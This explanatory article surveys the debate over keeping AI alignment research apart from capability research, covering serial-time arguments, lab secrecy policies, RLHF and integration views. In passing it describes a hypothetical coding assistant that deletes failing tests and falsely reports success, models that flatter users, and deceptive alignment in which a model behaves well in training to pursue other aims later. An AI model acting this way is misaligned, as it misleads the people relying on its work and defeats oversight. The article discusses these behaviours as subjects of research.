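# Should AI alignment research be kept separate from AI capability research?

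## What alignment and capability research are

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems try to do what their designers or users intend. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, such as write longer programs, solve harder mathematics problems, or work for hours without help. The same few companies do much of both, on the same models and often with the same techniques. Some people who worry about advanced AI therefore suspect that alignment research speeds up the development of the systems it is meant to make safe. Others think that nobody can do useful alignment research without working this way. They disagree about whether the two kinds of research can be separated, and about whether anyone should try to separate them.

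### How developers make a language model

Most of the argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers in stages.

The first stage is pretraining. The developer collects an enormous amount of text and cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 1.39 if that probability was 0.25, and about 0.69 if it was 0.5. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. A network cannot predict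 text well without picking up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, so pretraining is a large source of capability. But the resulting "base model" only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

Fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training the model to predict example conversations that contain good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers to a task, each answer gets a score, and the training program makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For code or mathematics, the score can come from an automatic check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from people's ratings of the outputs. Developers call everything after pretraining "post-training". In *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online reports that an international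 group of scientists found that improvements in capability come increasingly from this stage.

Alignment researchers work on the same stages. In 2026 Anthropic described training its model Claude on machine-written documents in the style of pretraining text. Some were about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and others were stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The documents improved alignment, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic also trained Claude on a small set of chats in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma. This reduced misbehaviour to zero on a rather different test, in which the model itself faces a dilemma and acts through software tools. The training process doesn't distinguish alignment work from other training, because the program adjusts parameters in the same way whether the documents are about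 ethics or organic chemistry.

Two more research areas come up throughout the dispute. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. Scalable oversight means developing methods for judging AI work that people cannot easily check on their own, usually with help from other AI systems.

### Properties of systems, and of research only by extension

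Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "alignment" and "capabilities" describe AI systems first, and research only by extension. The words work well for systems, because how much a model can do is a separate question from what it is trying to do. Language models have made the first question more meaningful, because they tend to improve on many tasks at once, including tasks outside their training.

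It is difficult to sort research by whether it makes systems more aligned or more capable. Ngo pointed out that the effects of good research are hard to predict, since a real discovery about neural networks will probably be useful in several ways. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Those who expect alignment to be very hard regard most current work as useless or harmful, while more optimistic researchers see it as progress. Much machine learning research improves performance on a narrow task and fits neither category, so comparing the number of "alignment researchers" with the number of "capability researchers" is misleading. Ngo preferred to place research on a spectrum, based on its focus and approach.

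Research on truthfulness can improve both capability and alignment. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) splits truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (being as confident as one's record warrants) and honesty. Suppose that a model gives false answers to 300 of 1,000 medical questions. In 200 cases it lacks the relevant fact. In the other 100 it answers correctly when asked in a neutral way, but repeats a mistake that the user seems to believe. One team trains the model on medical textbooks and removes 100 of the errors caused by missing facts. Another trains it to stop flattering users and removes the 100 dishonest answers. Both teams can report that truthfulness rose from 70% to 80%, though the textbooks made the model more capable and the training against flattery made it more aligned. A third team that rewards true answers would probably do some of each, and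 could not tell from the score how much. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to aim at calibration and honesty, because higher accuracy plainly advances general capability. Critics use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains like the textbook team's as progress on safety.

Work like the third team's is called dual-use research because its results serve both a protective purpose and a risky one. The term came from fields such as biology, where the risky use is usually a weapon. In this debate, it mostly means alignment work that also advances capabilities.

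Some researchers would avoid the difficulty by classifying work according to its aim, so that alignment research is whatever people do mainly to make AI systems aligned. This definition is easy to apply to one's own work and suits advice about what to work on, but it is less useful to funders and readers. It would exclude valuable interpretability results from a scientist who studies neural networks out of curiosity, and it would allow someone who builds a frontier model "so that we can study it" to call a large capability project alignment research.

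### Three definitions of alignment

People in the dispute also mean different things by "alignment", which causes some of their disagreement about separation. In one hypothetical case, a user asks a coding assistant to repair a program so that all the tests pass, and the assistant deletes the failing tests and reports success. A researcher then finds a way to train the behaviour out.

Under the intent definition, a system is aligned to the degree that it tries to do what its designers or users intend. A researcher who gets a coding assistant to try to repair a program, rather than just make it look repaired, has done alignment work. An assistant that honestly attempts the repair and fails is also aligned, but not very capable. Teaching it more about programming would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. The two goals are therefore distinct, and the remaining question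 about separating the research is the practical one of whether methods that change what a system tries to do also increase what it can do.

The intent definition leaves unclear what it means for a neural network to "try" to do something. The training objective does not settle this, just as evolution's selection of humans for reproduction does not show that every human wants to reproduce. People also easily confuse "tries to do what we intend" with "does what we intend". The designers of a chess program intend it to win, so on the second reading every gain in playing strength is a gain in alignment, and alignment is no longer distinct from capability. Funders tend to define alignment somewhat more broadly than by motives alone. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for example, takes alignment research to cover building and deploying AI that follows human intent, avoids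 harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control.

Companies can use "aligned" in a more commercial sense, to mean useful to the customer. A model that deletes tests then has a product defect, and a researcher who fixes it has improved the product. If "capability" means anything that makes an AI system more useful, alignment research is part of capability research by definition, and demanding that the two be kept separate makes no sense. Alignment would not be neglected, since firms have good reason to pay for it, at least where the loss in performance (the "alignment tax") is small.

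Even on the customer's definition, though, not all capability research is alignment research. Faster chips, better programming libraries and new network designs such as the transformer all make AI more useful without affecting what any system is trying to do. A highly competent system with no regard for people could also be useful, earning its owner a great deal of money for as long as the owner managed to contain it. Adopting this definition settles the separation question only by a choice of words and doesn't address the worry that prompted it.

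The strictest definition of alignment research includes only methods that keep working on systems more capable than the people who must judge their work. The fix for the coding assistant doesn't qualify if it relies on an engineer reading the code and noticing the missing tests, because it will fail once the code is too complex for the engineer to understand. By this standard, much of what companies call alignment is ordinary product work. Even Anthropic's drop to zero was measured on a test that people designed for a current model, so it supports only a tentative guess about a system that can recognize such tests. UK AISI warns more generally that methods suited to today's models may not hold up as systems become more capable and autonomous.

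A separate research effort is easiest to justify under this last definition, because companies can keep increasing capability without such methods, at least for a while, and customers do not yet need them. Even so, researchers may not be able to develop these methods in isolation from capability research. They may need very capable models to test their ideas on, and no definition can settle whether they do.

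### Where differential progress comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first stated the argument for favouring alignment work over other AI research in 2002, in *Existential Risks*, a paper on threats to the long-term future of humanity. He argued that someone will probably break a ban on a technology with large commercial potential, and that for some technologies a single breach could be fatal. But he thought people could influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in which order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating nanomachines should come before the machines. He counted developments that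 help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country made them. As the EA Forum's *Differential progress* explains, he offered the idea as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

When Bostrom first applied this idea to AI, he listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth promoting. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help against other dangers, particularly those from nanotechnology.

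Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later applied the principle within AI and widened it from technologies to ideas. They recommended that progress on AI safety outpace progress on AI capability, so that safe superhuman systems come before arbitrary ones. LessWrong's *Differential intellectual progress*, which summarises their work, explains that a safe advanced AI requires both the capability and a theory of how to make it safe, whereas an unsafe one requires only the capability. Faster computers and better algorithms bring both closer, but on their own they are enough only for an unsafe one.

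By 2014, when Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*, the principle applied to AI as a danger in its own right. In Betz's (2017) reconstruction of the book's arguments, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the principle supports a policy of slowing the development of machine superintelligence. One argument against this policy is that society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is visibly under way, and an effort that starts early will take longer to succeed, which leaves more time to prepare.

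This reasoning also applies to funding. Tomasik (2015), in *Differential intellectual progress as a positive-sum project*, recommended the AI work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, as one way to give society more time to plan. In *Exciting announcement launching our grant for underexplored approaches to AI safety*, the Foresight Institute appeals to differential technology development in its call for proposals. Governments now fund work with a similar purpose. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025 to accelerate alignment research, has raised its total support to £27 million.

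### Side effects, and what would have happened anyway

Differential progress is about how fast alignment advances relative to capability. It gives a reason to fund alignment research, and a project that also advances capability could still qualify if it advances alignment more. People use two further ideas to judge such cases.

A capabilities externality is a gain in general AI capability that alignment research causes as a side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain it by comparing two new models that improve on an existing one. Both score better on the same safety measure, but only the second is also more capable in general, and that added capability is the externality. A more intelligent model may avoid some accidents and cause others, so they do not call the externality bad in itself. They object that it makes the effect on overall safety unclear, and that capability progress would have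 brought some of the safety gain by default. They ask researchers to measure both safety and capability, and to improve the balance between them.

The counterfactual effect of a piece of work is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose an alignment team publishes a training method that also makes models better at programming, and a commercial team would have found the method three months later. The publication then brings the capability gain forward by only three months, however large the jump in programming scores. If nobody else would have found the alignment benefit for three years, the project looks much better than a comparison of test scores would suggest. Defenders of dual-use work rely on this reasoning because so many well-paid people work on capability that most advances there would come soon anyway. But the same reasoning can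 also reduce the credit given to alignment work. A commenter in the online discussion *What are the best examples of progress in AI Safety research* concedes that any effective algorithm from safety researchers would likely have appeared later without them. Estimates of these delays are also guesses, since nobody can observe what would have happened if the team had not published.

### Four positions

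Some people think alignment researchers should keep their work separate from capability research, because any findings that spread to capability research shorten the time left to solve alignment. Others want the same organisations to do both together on the most capable models, which fits the statement in Anthropic's constitution for Claude that safety and beneficial AI are complementary goals. A third group would judge each project separately, weighing how much it is likely to help alignment against how much capability it adds beyond what would have come anyway. A fourth group thinks the two kinds of research now overlap so much that the distinction no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

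## The case for keeping alignment work apart

People who favour separation doubt that extra alignment work can make up for the time lost when that work speeds up AI in general. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a numerical version of this argument in 2022. He was responding to researchers who admitted that their work advanced capability but thought it did good on balance because it advanced alignment more.

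### Soares's toy model

Suppose that aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can split 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. More realistically, 1,800 people could finish them in ten, if a tenth of them did the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years fall into four chunks of 25 years. People can work on the four chunks at once, but each chunk takes at least 25 years because each step in it depends on the one before. Soares calls this kind of time "serial time".

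Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research, of which 900 can be done in parallel and the other 100 consist of four chunks that each take 25 years, however many researchers there are. If powerful AI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. A project that completed all 900 years of parallel research but brought powerful AI forward by two years would leave each of the four chunks a year short. Researchers would have done 996 of the 1,000 person-years, and alignment would still be unsolved. Soares called the loss of those two years "a death sentence". Comparing units of alignment progress with units of capability progress misses this problem, because it treats all person-years as interchangeable.

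Soares chose numbers that have powerful AI arriving at almost the same time as the serial research would finish. If powerful AI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm in the model, and if it were 20 years away, alignment would fail either way. It is more realistic to treat the date as uncertain. If powerful AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 45 years from now, the serial research has a 50% chance of finishing first. Bringing AI forward by two years lowers this to 45%. A project could make up for that loss if, for example, it raised the chance of finishing the parallel research from 60% to more than 67% (assuming the two chances are independent). Soares would dispute the 60%, because he thinks parallel labour is not the bottleneck and adding more of it would help little.

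### Which research is serial

Soares counts research as serial when it depends on having the right concepts, such as a theory of what minds are and how they pursue goals. In his reading of the history of science, fields such as quantum physics and mathematical analysis often grew up around slightly wrong ideas, and better ones came from a new generation that had learned the old ideas but was young enough to abandon them. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, however many people work on it. By contrast, thousands of people can observe the behaviour of present models at the same time. He places much current alignment work somewhere in between.

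Soares gave the same answer to people who say that alignment will be easier once researchers have a dangerous system to study. Even if the best scientists all switched to alignment at that point, they would add many researcher-years of work but have few calendar years to do it in. He expected a handful of years at most, because several groups would make the key discoveries at about the same time, and would publish them or fail to protect them from theft.

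Critics pointed out that his examples all came from mathematics and theory. Engineering is easier to divide among many people, as rapid technical progress during wartime suggests. A defender replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Much of the disagreement is about whether today's methods need refining or replacing. Someone who expects better versions of current training and monitoring to be enough has little reason to think that alignment work comes in 25-year chunks.

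Soares still favoured some theoretical research that might advance capability, mainly "agent foundations", the mathematical study of goal-directed systems. This work is more serial than most alignment research. If it went so well that it increased capability, he expected it to solve a good part of alignment too. He also thought the people who do it are unlikely to publish record-breaking machine learning results, and that mainstream researchers would be slow to pick up a leaked breakthrough because they are focused on other work. The last two reasons are weaker, since they would no longer hold if AI companies took an interest in the theory.

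He conceded that unusual research could do more damage. A mainstream result probably brings AI forward by only a few months, because somebody else would soon have had the same idea. An unusual result is less likely to speed up AI, but it could do so by years. A 1% chance of bringing AI forward by eight years works out to about one month on average, the same as a 50% chance of two months. He therefore asked both kinds of researcher to be careful about what they publish.

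### Whether small gains matter

Few alignment projects could bring AI forward by two years, and researchers often defend smaller accelerations by saying that others would soon have done the same work. Staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company, rejected this defence in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. They pointed out that few people work at the frontier of machine learning, so an idea that seems obvious to one researcher may not occur to the others. The accelerations would also add up if every alignment researcher reasoned this way. Fifty teams that each brought AI forward by two weeks would together bring it forward by about two years, as much as Soares's fatal project.

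They also argued that a small gain now has large effects later, because progress is exponential. A critic who had worked on alignment at DeepMind replied that this does not follow. If capability C grows according to dC/dt = kC, a 10% gain makes every later level of capability arrive ln(1.1)/k sooner, whenever the gain happens. If capability doubles every year, that is about seven weeks.

An early gain matters more if growth feeds on itself more strongly. Suppose capability C follows dC/dt = kC², perhaps because better AI attracts investment and helps with AI research. Capability then grows without limit as it approaches a definite date, and a 10% gain removes about 9% of the time left until that date, which is nearly two years if the date is 20 years away and about two months if it is two years away. The Conjecture staff did not want to spend time on a quantitative model because they thought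 nobody understood AI progress well enough to build a good one. Without a model, their warning about compounding gives little reason to think that a seven-week acceleration will grow much larger.

### Secrecy at MIRI

MIRI had acted on similar worries four years before Soares published his toy model. In MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), Soares announced that the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside the institute unless somebody decided to release them, usually for a specific expected safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to the question of how open researchers should be about dangerous work. At the time, AI researchers routinely posted their papers online for free before peer review.

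Soares explained the risk by comparing interval arithmetic with probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer stores a lower and an upper bound for every number, so the user knows how large the error could be. This makes no calculation faster, so whoever discovers it can safely tell everyone. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it throughout. A successful theory of alignment might resemble either one. MIRI thought nobody could tell which in advance, because the ideas that follow from an insight may take five or ten years to appear. That called for long delays before publication. Soares added that the danger would be smaller if existing methods were already close to powerful AI, since new theory would then have little time to influence them.

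The policy also had a psychological purpose. Researchers who knew their insights might advance AI capabilities found themselves avoiding large areas of thought. At MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew the ideas would be kept private, they reported thinking more freely. Soares expected secrecy to make recruitment harder and reduce outside feedback and funding, and he recognised that other people might waste time rediscovering the same results. On balance, he still expected the policy to speed up research.

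MIRI's main project tried to find a new basis for AI that would be easier to align than current machine learning. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", and that he did not know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI published some other work, such as a new mathematical way to describe an agent and its surroundings, but kept most of its research private. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the secrecy stopped anything dangerous from spreading, or whether an outside critic would have found the problem sooner.

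Donors have the same difficulty. When people discussed MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a commenter asked for at least rough costs and working hours for the hidden projects. A MIRI employee replied that the commenter had somewhat overstated how much MIRI withheld for fear of speeding up AI, and that this fear was not why MIRI doesn't publish a full list of its outputs and spending.

### Other groups' rules

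Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* sets more detailed rules for "infohazards", which here means information that would speed up the arrival of powerful AI if it spread. Staff mark each project as secret, private or public. They may discuss a secret project only with people on a written list, and a private one only with named groups. Any project that could conceivably lead to capability progress starts as secret. Staff may publish a private project only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including a senior manager, loses their job.

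Conjecture's secrecy rules cover code and techniques that train networks faster. They also cover the company's interest in such a technique, even a published one, because that interest might draw attention to it. Conjecture justified this strictness by calculating that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. With a 99% chance each, it is 74%, and with 90%, it is 4%. For five people at 95%, it would be 77%. Secrecy therefore works best in small groups, which limits how many researchers can build on an idea.

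Some people would go further and keep nearly all new ideas about AI within private circles of trusted alignment researchers. They reason that far more people are trying to build powerful AI than to align it, so a published idea will mostly help the builders. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes a more modest norm. An "exfohazard" is information that does harm if it spreads beyond the people who hold it. Under this norm, researchers would not share what a colleague told them if that colleague considers it dangerous to spread, even if they disagree. This would let people with different views of AI risk talk to one another. The norm is hard to follow perfectly, because someone may rederive an idea with the help of a half-remembered conversation and believe they found it independently.

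### Ideas withheld, and who gets the credit

The best-known example of a withheld idea is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) reports that Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, knew of the technique more than a year before it became mainstream. As Ngo understands it, she did not publicise it widely because she worried about speeding up capability progress. The Conjecture staff give a similar account of a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a language model. They believe the delay slowed progress drastically, because AI companies began to train models to reason this way once the technique was public. The DeepMind critic asked what evidence they had for "drastically", and the delay alone does not show how much the companies would have done with the technique in the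 meantime.

In the discussion under Ngo's post, a member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague described a second case, from the group's first retreat in early 2023. The researchers there discussed how language models were limited by having no scratchpad, a place to work things out as people do on paper. They also discussed why the models would be bad at carrying out tasks on their own, and how "harnesses", programs that let a model use tools and work in steps, could help. They saw these ideas as easy capability gains, so they wrote nothing about them and went back to theory. The member thought the group would probably have become larger, richer and more famous if it had pursued them. Instead it had trouble keeping staff and finding money until its funding improved in 2026.

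This is a serious practical objection to restraint, because a movement that rewards only visible work will gradually lose the people who hold back. The group's member noted that researchers who join an AI company and later resign in protest win more recognition than those who never joined. He also thought that few people can turn down money and status for long. Most, in his view, convince themselves that the profitable work is harmless, and intelligent people just find better reasons to believe it. Another commenter answered that he could probably earn ten times as much in capability research but had no trouble refusing because he did not want to die.

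Ngo replied that groups that give credit for restraint will achieve more in the long run, even if they stay small. Other commenters proposed ways to record restraint. A researcher could write an idea down and publish a hash of it, a short code calculated from the text. The hash keeps the text secret but lets the researcher prove later that it existed. But a hash does not prove that the idea was any good, and a researcher could register a hundred ideas and reveal only the ones that worked. One commenter who had considered doing this decided that a convincing record would take too much writing, and perhaps experiments as well. Another suggested giving negative credit for harmful publications, since anyone can claim to have held something back. Publications are at least visible, though somebody would still have to estimate how much each one sped up AI progress.

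### Rediscovery and fear

Withholding an idea achieves little if others soon find it. Part of the Prague group's story supports this objection, because independent programmers released AutoGPT, a popular harness for GPT-4, in the same spring. The group's silence is unlikely to have delayed harnesses by more than a few months. The history of chain-of-thought prompting suggests that other ideas can stay within a small circle for much longer, so the value of secrecy varies widely between ideas.

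Some defenders of secrecy argue that if others are bound to find an idea on the way to powerful AI, an alignment researcher can wait until somebody else publishes it and then discuss it openly. This works well when the alignment research that follows is quick, but badly for the serial research that Soares most wants to protect. Other people cannot begin the next step of that research until they know about the last one, so secrecy can use up serial time too. MIRI acknowledged in 2018 that the later it released a result, the less time others would have to build on it.

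Fear of side effects can also stop useful work. Some critics think alignment researchers would do more good if they stopped worrying about timelines altogether. They argue that people tend to dread making things worse more than they value making things better, and take vague harms more seriously than equally vague benefits. As a result, they say, people who care about AI risk leave influential companies and research posts to people who care less. Their opponents answer that researchers should not ignore a real harm just because it is frightening. Speeding up AI slightly may be worth a large gain in safety, but some projects would speed it up a lot for a small gain. Reports from the MIRI retreats suggest that fear does inhibit researchers and that privacy helps, though they come from a small group of people describing their own thinking. People who want to do both kinds of research together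 add that secrecy and forbidden questions damage science.

### If AI systems supply the serial thinking

Soares's model assumes that people do the serial research at human speed. The timing would change if AI systems became good enough to do it some time before they became dangerous. If people work alone for H years and AI systems then do the work for A years at s times human speed, the serial progress is H + sA years. In the case that Soares called fatal, the research needs 25 years and powerful AI arrives after 24. If AI systems do the work in the last of those years, they need to be only twice as fast as people, since 23 + 2 = 25. If powerful AI is only ten years away and AI systems do the work for the last two years, they must be 8.5 times as fast as people. The field also wouldn't have to wait for a new generation of scientists if developers could train a fresh model on different ideas.

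AI saves less time if people must check its results. A computer can check a formal proof, but it can less easily check whether a new concept of "trying" or "intending" is the right one. If a fifth of each 25-year chunk still requires human judgement, the chunk takes at least five years however fast the AI is, and seven years if the AI is ten times as fast as people. People would also have to be able to trust the systems' ideas about alignment. And, as Ngo warns, a model that is good at alignment research will be good at capability research too, so its developers could use it in ways that shorten the time available for alignment work.

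If AI researchers work ten times as fast as humans, a year of alignment research with their help is worth ten years without it. A discovery that brings the whole process forward by two years without shortening the assisted period loses only as much serial progress as AI researchers could make in about ten weeks. A discovery that shortens the assisted period by a year loses the equivalent of ten years of unassisted progress. On these assumptions, the case for restraint is weaker for early discoveries and much stronger for anything that shortens the period between useful AI researchers and dangerous ones.

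Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, would rather get the extra thinking from people. MIRI's strategy update for 2024 reports that both think humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would first enhance human intelligence, for example by running copies of human minds on computers, and then leave alignment to the smarter people. One supporter of enhancement guessed that highly enhanced adults could exist in 30 years. Alignment researchers could not gain that much time by holding back their own papers, and since 2023 MIRI has worked mainly for an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI.

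## The case for doing both together

Supporters of combined research doubt that alignment researchers could make good use of the time that separation might save. They think people learn how AI systems go wrong by building them, fixing the first faults and seeing which ones remain. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, argued for this view in detail in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He was defending RLHF, but most of his reasoning applies to any alignment work that also makes AI more useful.

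### Basic methods before harder problems

Christiano considers training on people's ratings, as in RLHF, the simplest plausible way to align a model, but he expected simple versions of it to have problems. People cannot easily judge the consequences of complicated actions, and a model might behave well until it could do serious damage too quickly for anyone to correct. But many of the remedies also train a model on judgements that take a lot of effort to obtain. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Nobody could try this on a language model without a working way to train it on people's verdicts.

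Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought that training on human judgements would cost too much to be practical, so they took no interest in what might go wrong with it later. Much of the earlier alignment research also matters only if human judgements are too expensive. If a model needs ten million ratings to learn a task, researchers should look for ways to manage with fewer, but if it needs 50,000, they can move on to cases where the raters are wrong. Researchers had to build the method to find out how many ratings it needed. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) supports this account, stating that RLHF made the company's later methods possible, including Constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against written principles.

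Work defended as a first step may also never lead to a second. Ngo complains in *What just happened?* that researchers justified RLHF as preparation for better oversight, and that "to a first approximation" this never came. He does not count Constitutional AI, because it has AI systems do the judging instead of helping people verify what those systems do. Christiano himself denies that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and asks for an argument that each project addresses an important failure. By that standard, a team that defends its work as a first step should be able to describe the step that would follow.

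### Testing theories and learning to build

Christiano also thinks alignment researchers take weak arguments about future failures too seriously. One such failure is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. He thinks the existing arguments show that this could happen, but not that it is 90% likely rather than 50%. He considers it an open empirical question whether it would happen despite simple countermeasures.

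With a working system, researchers can try to produce a failure. They can train a model on the verdicts of people who are easy to fool, then ask better-equipped judges whether the model has learned to mislead those people. Critics worry that RLHF hides the symptoms of deeper problems. Christiano answers that researchers can still study models trained without it, and that developers who lacked RLHF would hide the same symptoms with cruder fixes. Real examples also persuade people. Few listeners are convinced by a warning that RLHF will not solve some speculative problem if nobody has built RLHF or seen the problem. But if a theory predicts a failure that requires abilities no current model has, the absence of that failure in an experiment is little evidence against the theory.

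Christiano's other general argument is about engineering skill. Yudkowsky often dismisses alignment proposals as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano replies that some of them are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters, and that engineers can build complicated things in small steps, learning from each one. An alignment community that avoided every problem whose solution would make AI useful might never do any engineering, and would then have great difficulty putting any good theory it found into practice.

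Some people advise doctoral students to pursue promising ideas even if they fear speeding up AI, because most such ideas fail. A student who drops every one never discovers this, learns less, and may come to believe that powerful AI is closer than it is. If an idea works alarmingly well, the student can leave it unpublished. Others answer that students can learn many of the same skills by reproducing known results and testing how robust they are, which does little to advance AI capabilities.

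### Why companies want the most capable models

If some failures appear only in very capable models, alignment researchers need such models to study. Anthropic gives this as a major reason for its existence, because it expects that many of the most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human level. It also argues that methods such as debate work only on large models, presumably because a weak model argues too badly to show whether debate helps the judge. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow, since larger models sometimes behave in ways smaller ones do not. And if large models are very dangerous, Anthropic thinks only work on large models can provide convincing evidence of the danger.

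New model designs can also make existing safety methods outdated. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a practical guide for people in both fields, points out that attackers have new ways to exploit models that accept long documents. Interpretability methods may need to change for "mixture of experts" networks, which use only some of their parts for each token.

Anthropic acknowledged a difficult trade-off between letting safety research speed up the deployment of dangerous technology and limiting the most safety-conscious researchers to systems far behind the frontier. It divided its research into three categories: capabilities, "alignment capabilities" (methods for making models more helpful, honest and harmless) and "alignment science" (finding out whether those methods work and will keep working). It generally did not publish the capability research. It trained the first version of Claude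 in spring 2022, used it for safety research first, and began deploying it once its lead over publicly available systems had narrowed.

Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *The Checklist* that the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology. He warns that it could lose that access by running short of computing power, botching a pretraining run or missing a change of paradigm. On this view, almost anything that keeps Anthropic competitive also supports its alignment research, and can be justified on those grounds.

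But researchers can study a frontier model without building it, if its developer gives them close enough access. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, said in the discussion under *What just happened?* that he thinks speeding up a favourite AI developer is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world. He prefers outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research, or the safety teams within the companies. Anthropic's reasons therefore support putting alignment researchers close to the best models more strongly than they support competing to build those models. Anthropic answers that research is not enough, because an organisation also has to know how to put new safety findings into real systems quickly.

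OpenAI puts more weight on learning from use. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, it would have to learn by treating weak systems with great caution, which is partly why it initially withheld its GPT-2 model. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it tries to make each one safe by learning from the one before, including by releasing it, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". It also wants to learn how to optimise safety and capability "under a unified objective", which would leave little to separate. Fortune (2025) reported in March that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had accused the company of rewriting its history. He thought the statement subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence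 of immediate danger.

A more recent case gives OpenAI's argument some support. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests and improve the model's alignment. It also began to monitor whole sequences of actions and gave users more control, then restored limited access. The company took this as further evidence for iterative deployment. The case shows that some failures appear only when people use a capable model for real work. It is weaker evidence for public release, since OpenAI found these failures through internal use.

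Integration also keeps worried people inside the teams that build AI. One supporter of integration guessed that if the most concerned fifth of capability researchers left to work on alignment, progress would slow by only 5 to 10%, and the researchers who remained would be those least inclined to listen to warnings. Marks, however, thinks that joining a company to gain political leverage is currently a weak plan, and he expects employees to lose influence as AI systems take over more of the research.

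### Safety as part of the design

Engineers in older fields have a simpler reason for integration. They regard an unsafe aircraft as a badly designed one. In his 2024 talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell applied this view to AI. He called the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap because it suggests that safety researchers have to fix a finished system someone else delivers, as though an alien spaceship had landed. Russell wants AI systems to be safe by construction, and he wants AI as a whole, not a separate safety field, to become more like aviation and nuclear power.

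Russell's kind of integration would rule out much of what Anthropic and OpenAI do. He describes large language models as black boxes about which nobody can make high-confidence safety claims, and he blames the companies for choosing that technology. He would rather build AI from parts that engineers understand, or restrict a system to choosing valid steps in a mathematical proof. He also works on "assistance games", in which a machine must serve a person's interests but is uncertain what they are. Under certain assumptions, such a machine has reason to defer to the person and to let itself be switched off.

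Progress on these designs would advance both capability and alignment. But Russell admitted that they were not ready to replace ChatGPT, and one of the successes he reported was an assistance game in Minecraft. His principle supports joint work on new kinds of AI more than joint work on language models, since nobody yet knows how to make language models safe by construction.

### What makes alignment research good science

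Marks defended integration on scientific grounds in a 2026 reply to Ngo's criticism of the field. He argued that the line between alignment and capability doesn't match any natural division in the subject, so people who study one keep running into questions about the other. For example, someone who wants to know why a model flatters its users may first have to find out how models learn from ratings in general. He thought that researchers who avoid such questions do worse science, and that those who pursue them but keep the research secret also hold science back.

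Marks also thinks that skipping simple methods almost always backfires. Suppose a team trains a model through debate and its accuracy on hard questions rises from 60% to 75%. The model has also learned from thousands of human verdicts, and ordinary RLHF with the same number of verdicts might have reached 73%. In that case, debate added only two of the fifteen points. The team could not know this unless somebody had already made the simpler method work. So Marks thinks Christiano was right to start with RLHF, even though Christiano was more interested in what would come after it.

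Marks also distrusts progress that people can recognise only through argument. Practical applications help show which insights are real, and he thinks researchers without them are liable to follow intellectual fads. Safety researchers who work on the systems that customers use may also notice simple improvements, such as training tasks that are harder to cheat on, and they get practice at adding safeguards quickly. But Marks concedes that companies could often give this work to people with no special interest in safety. A safety researcher who takes it on may therefore just free a colleague to work on capability.

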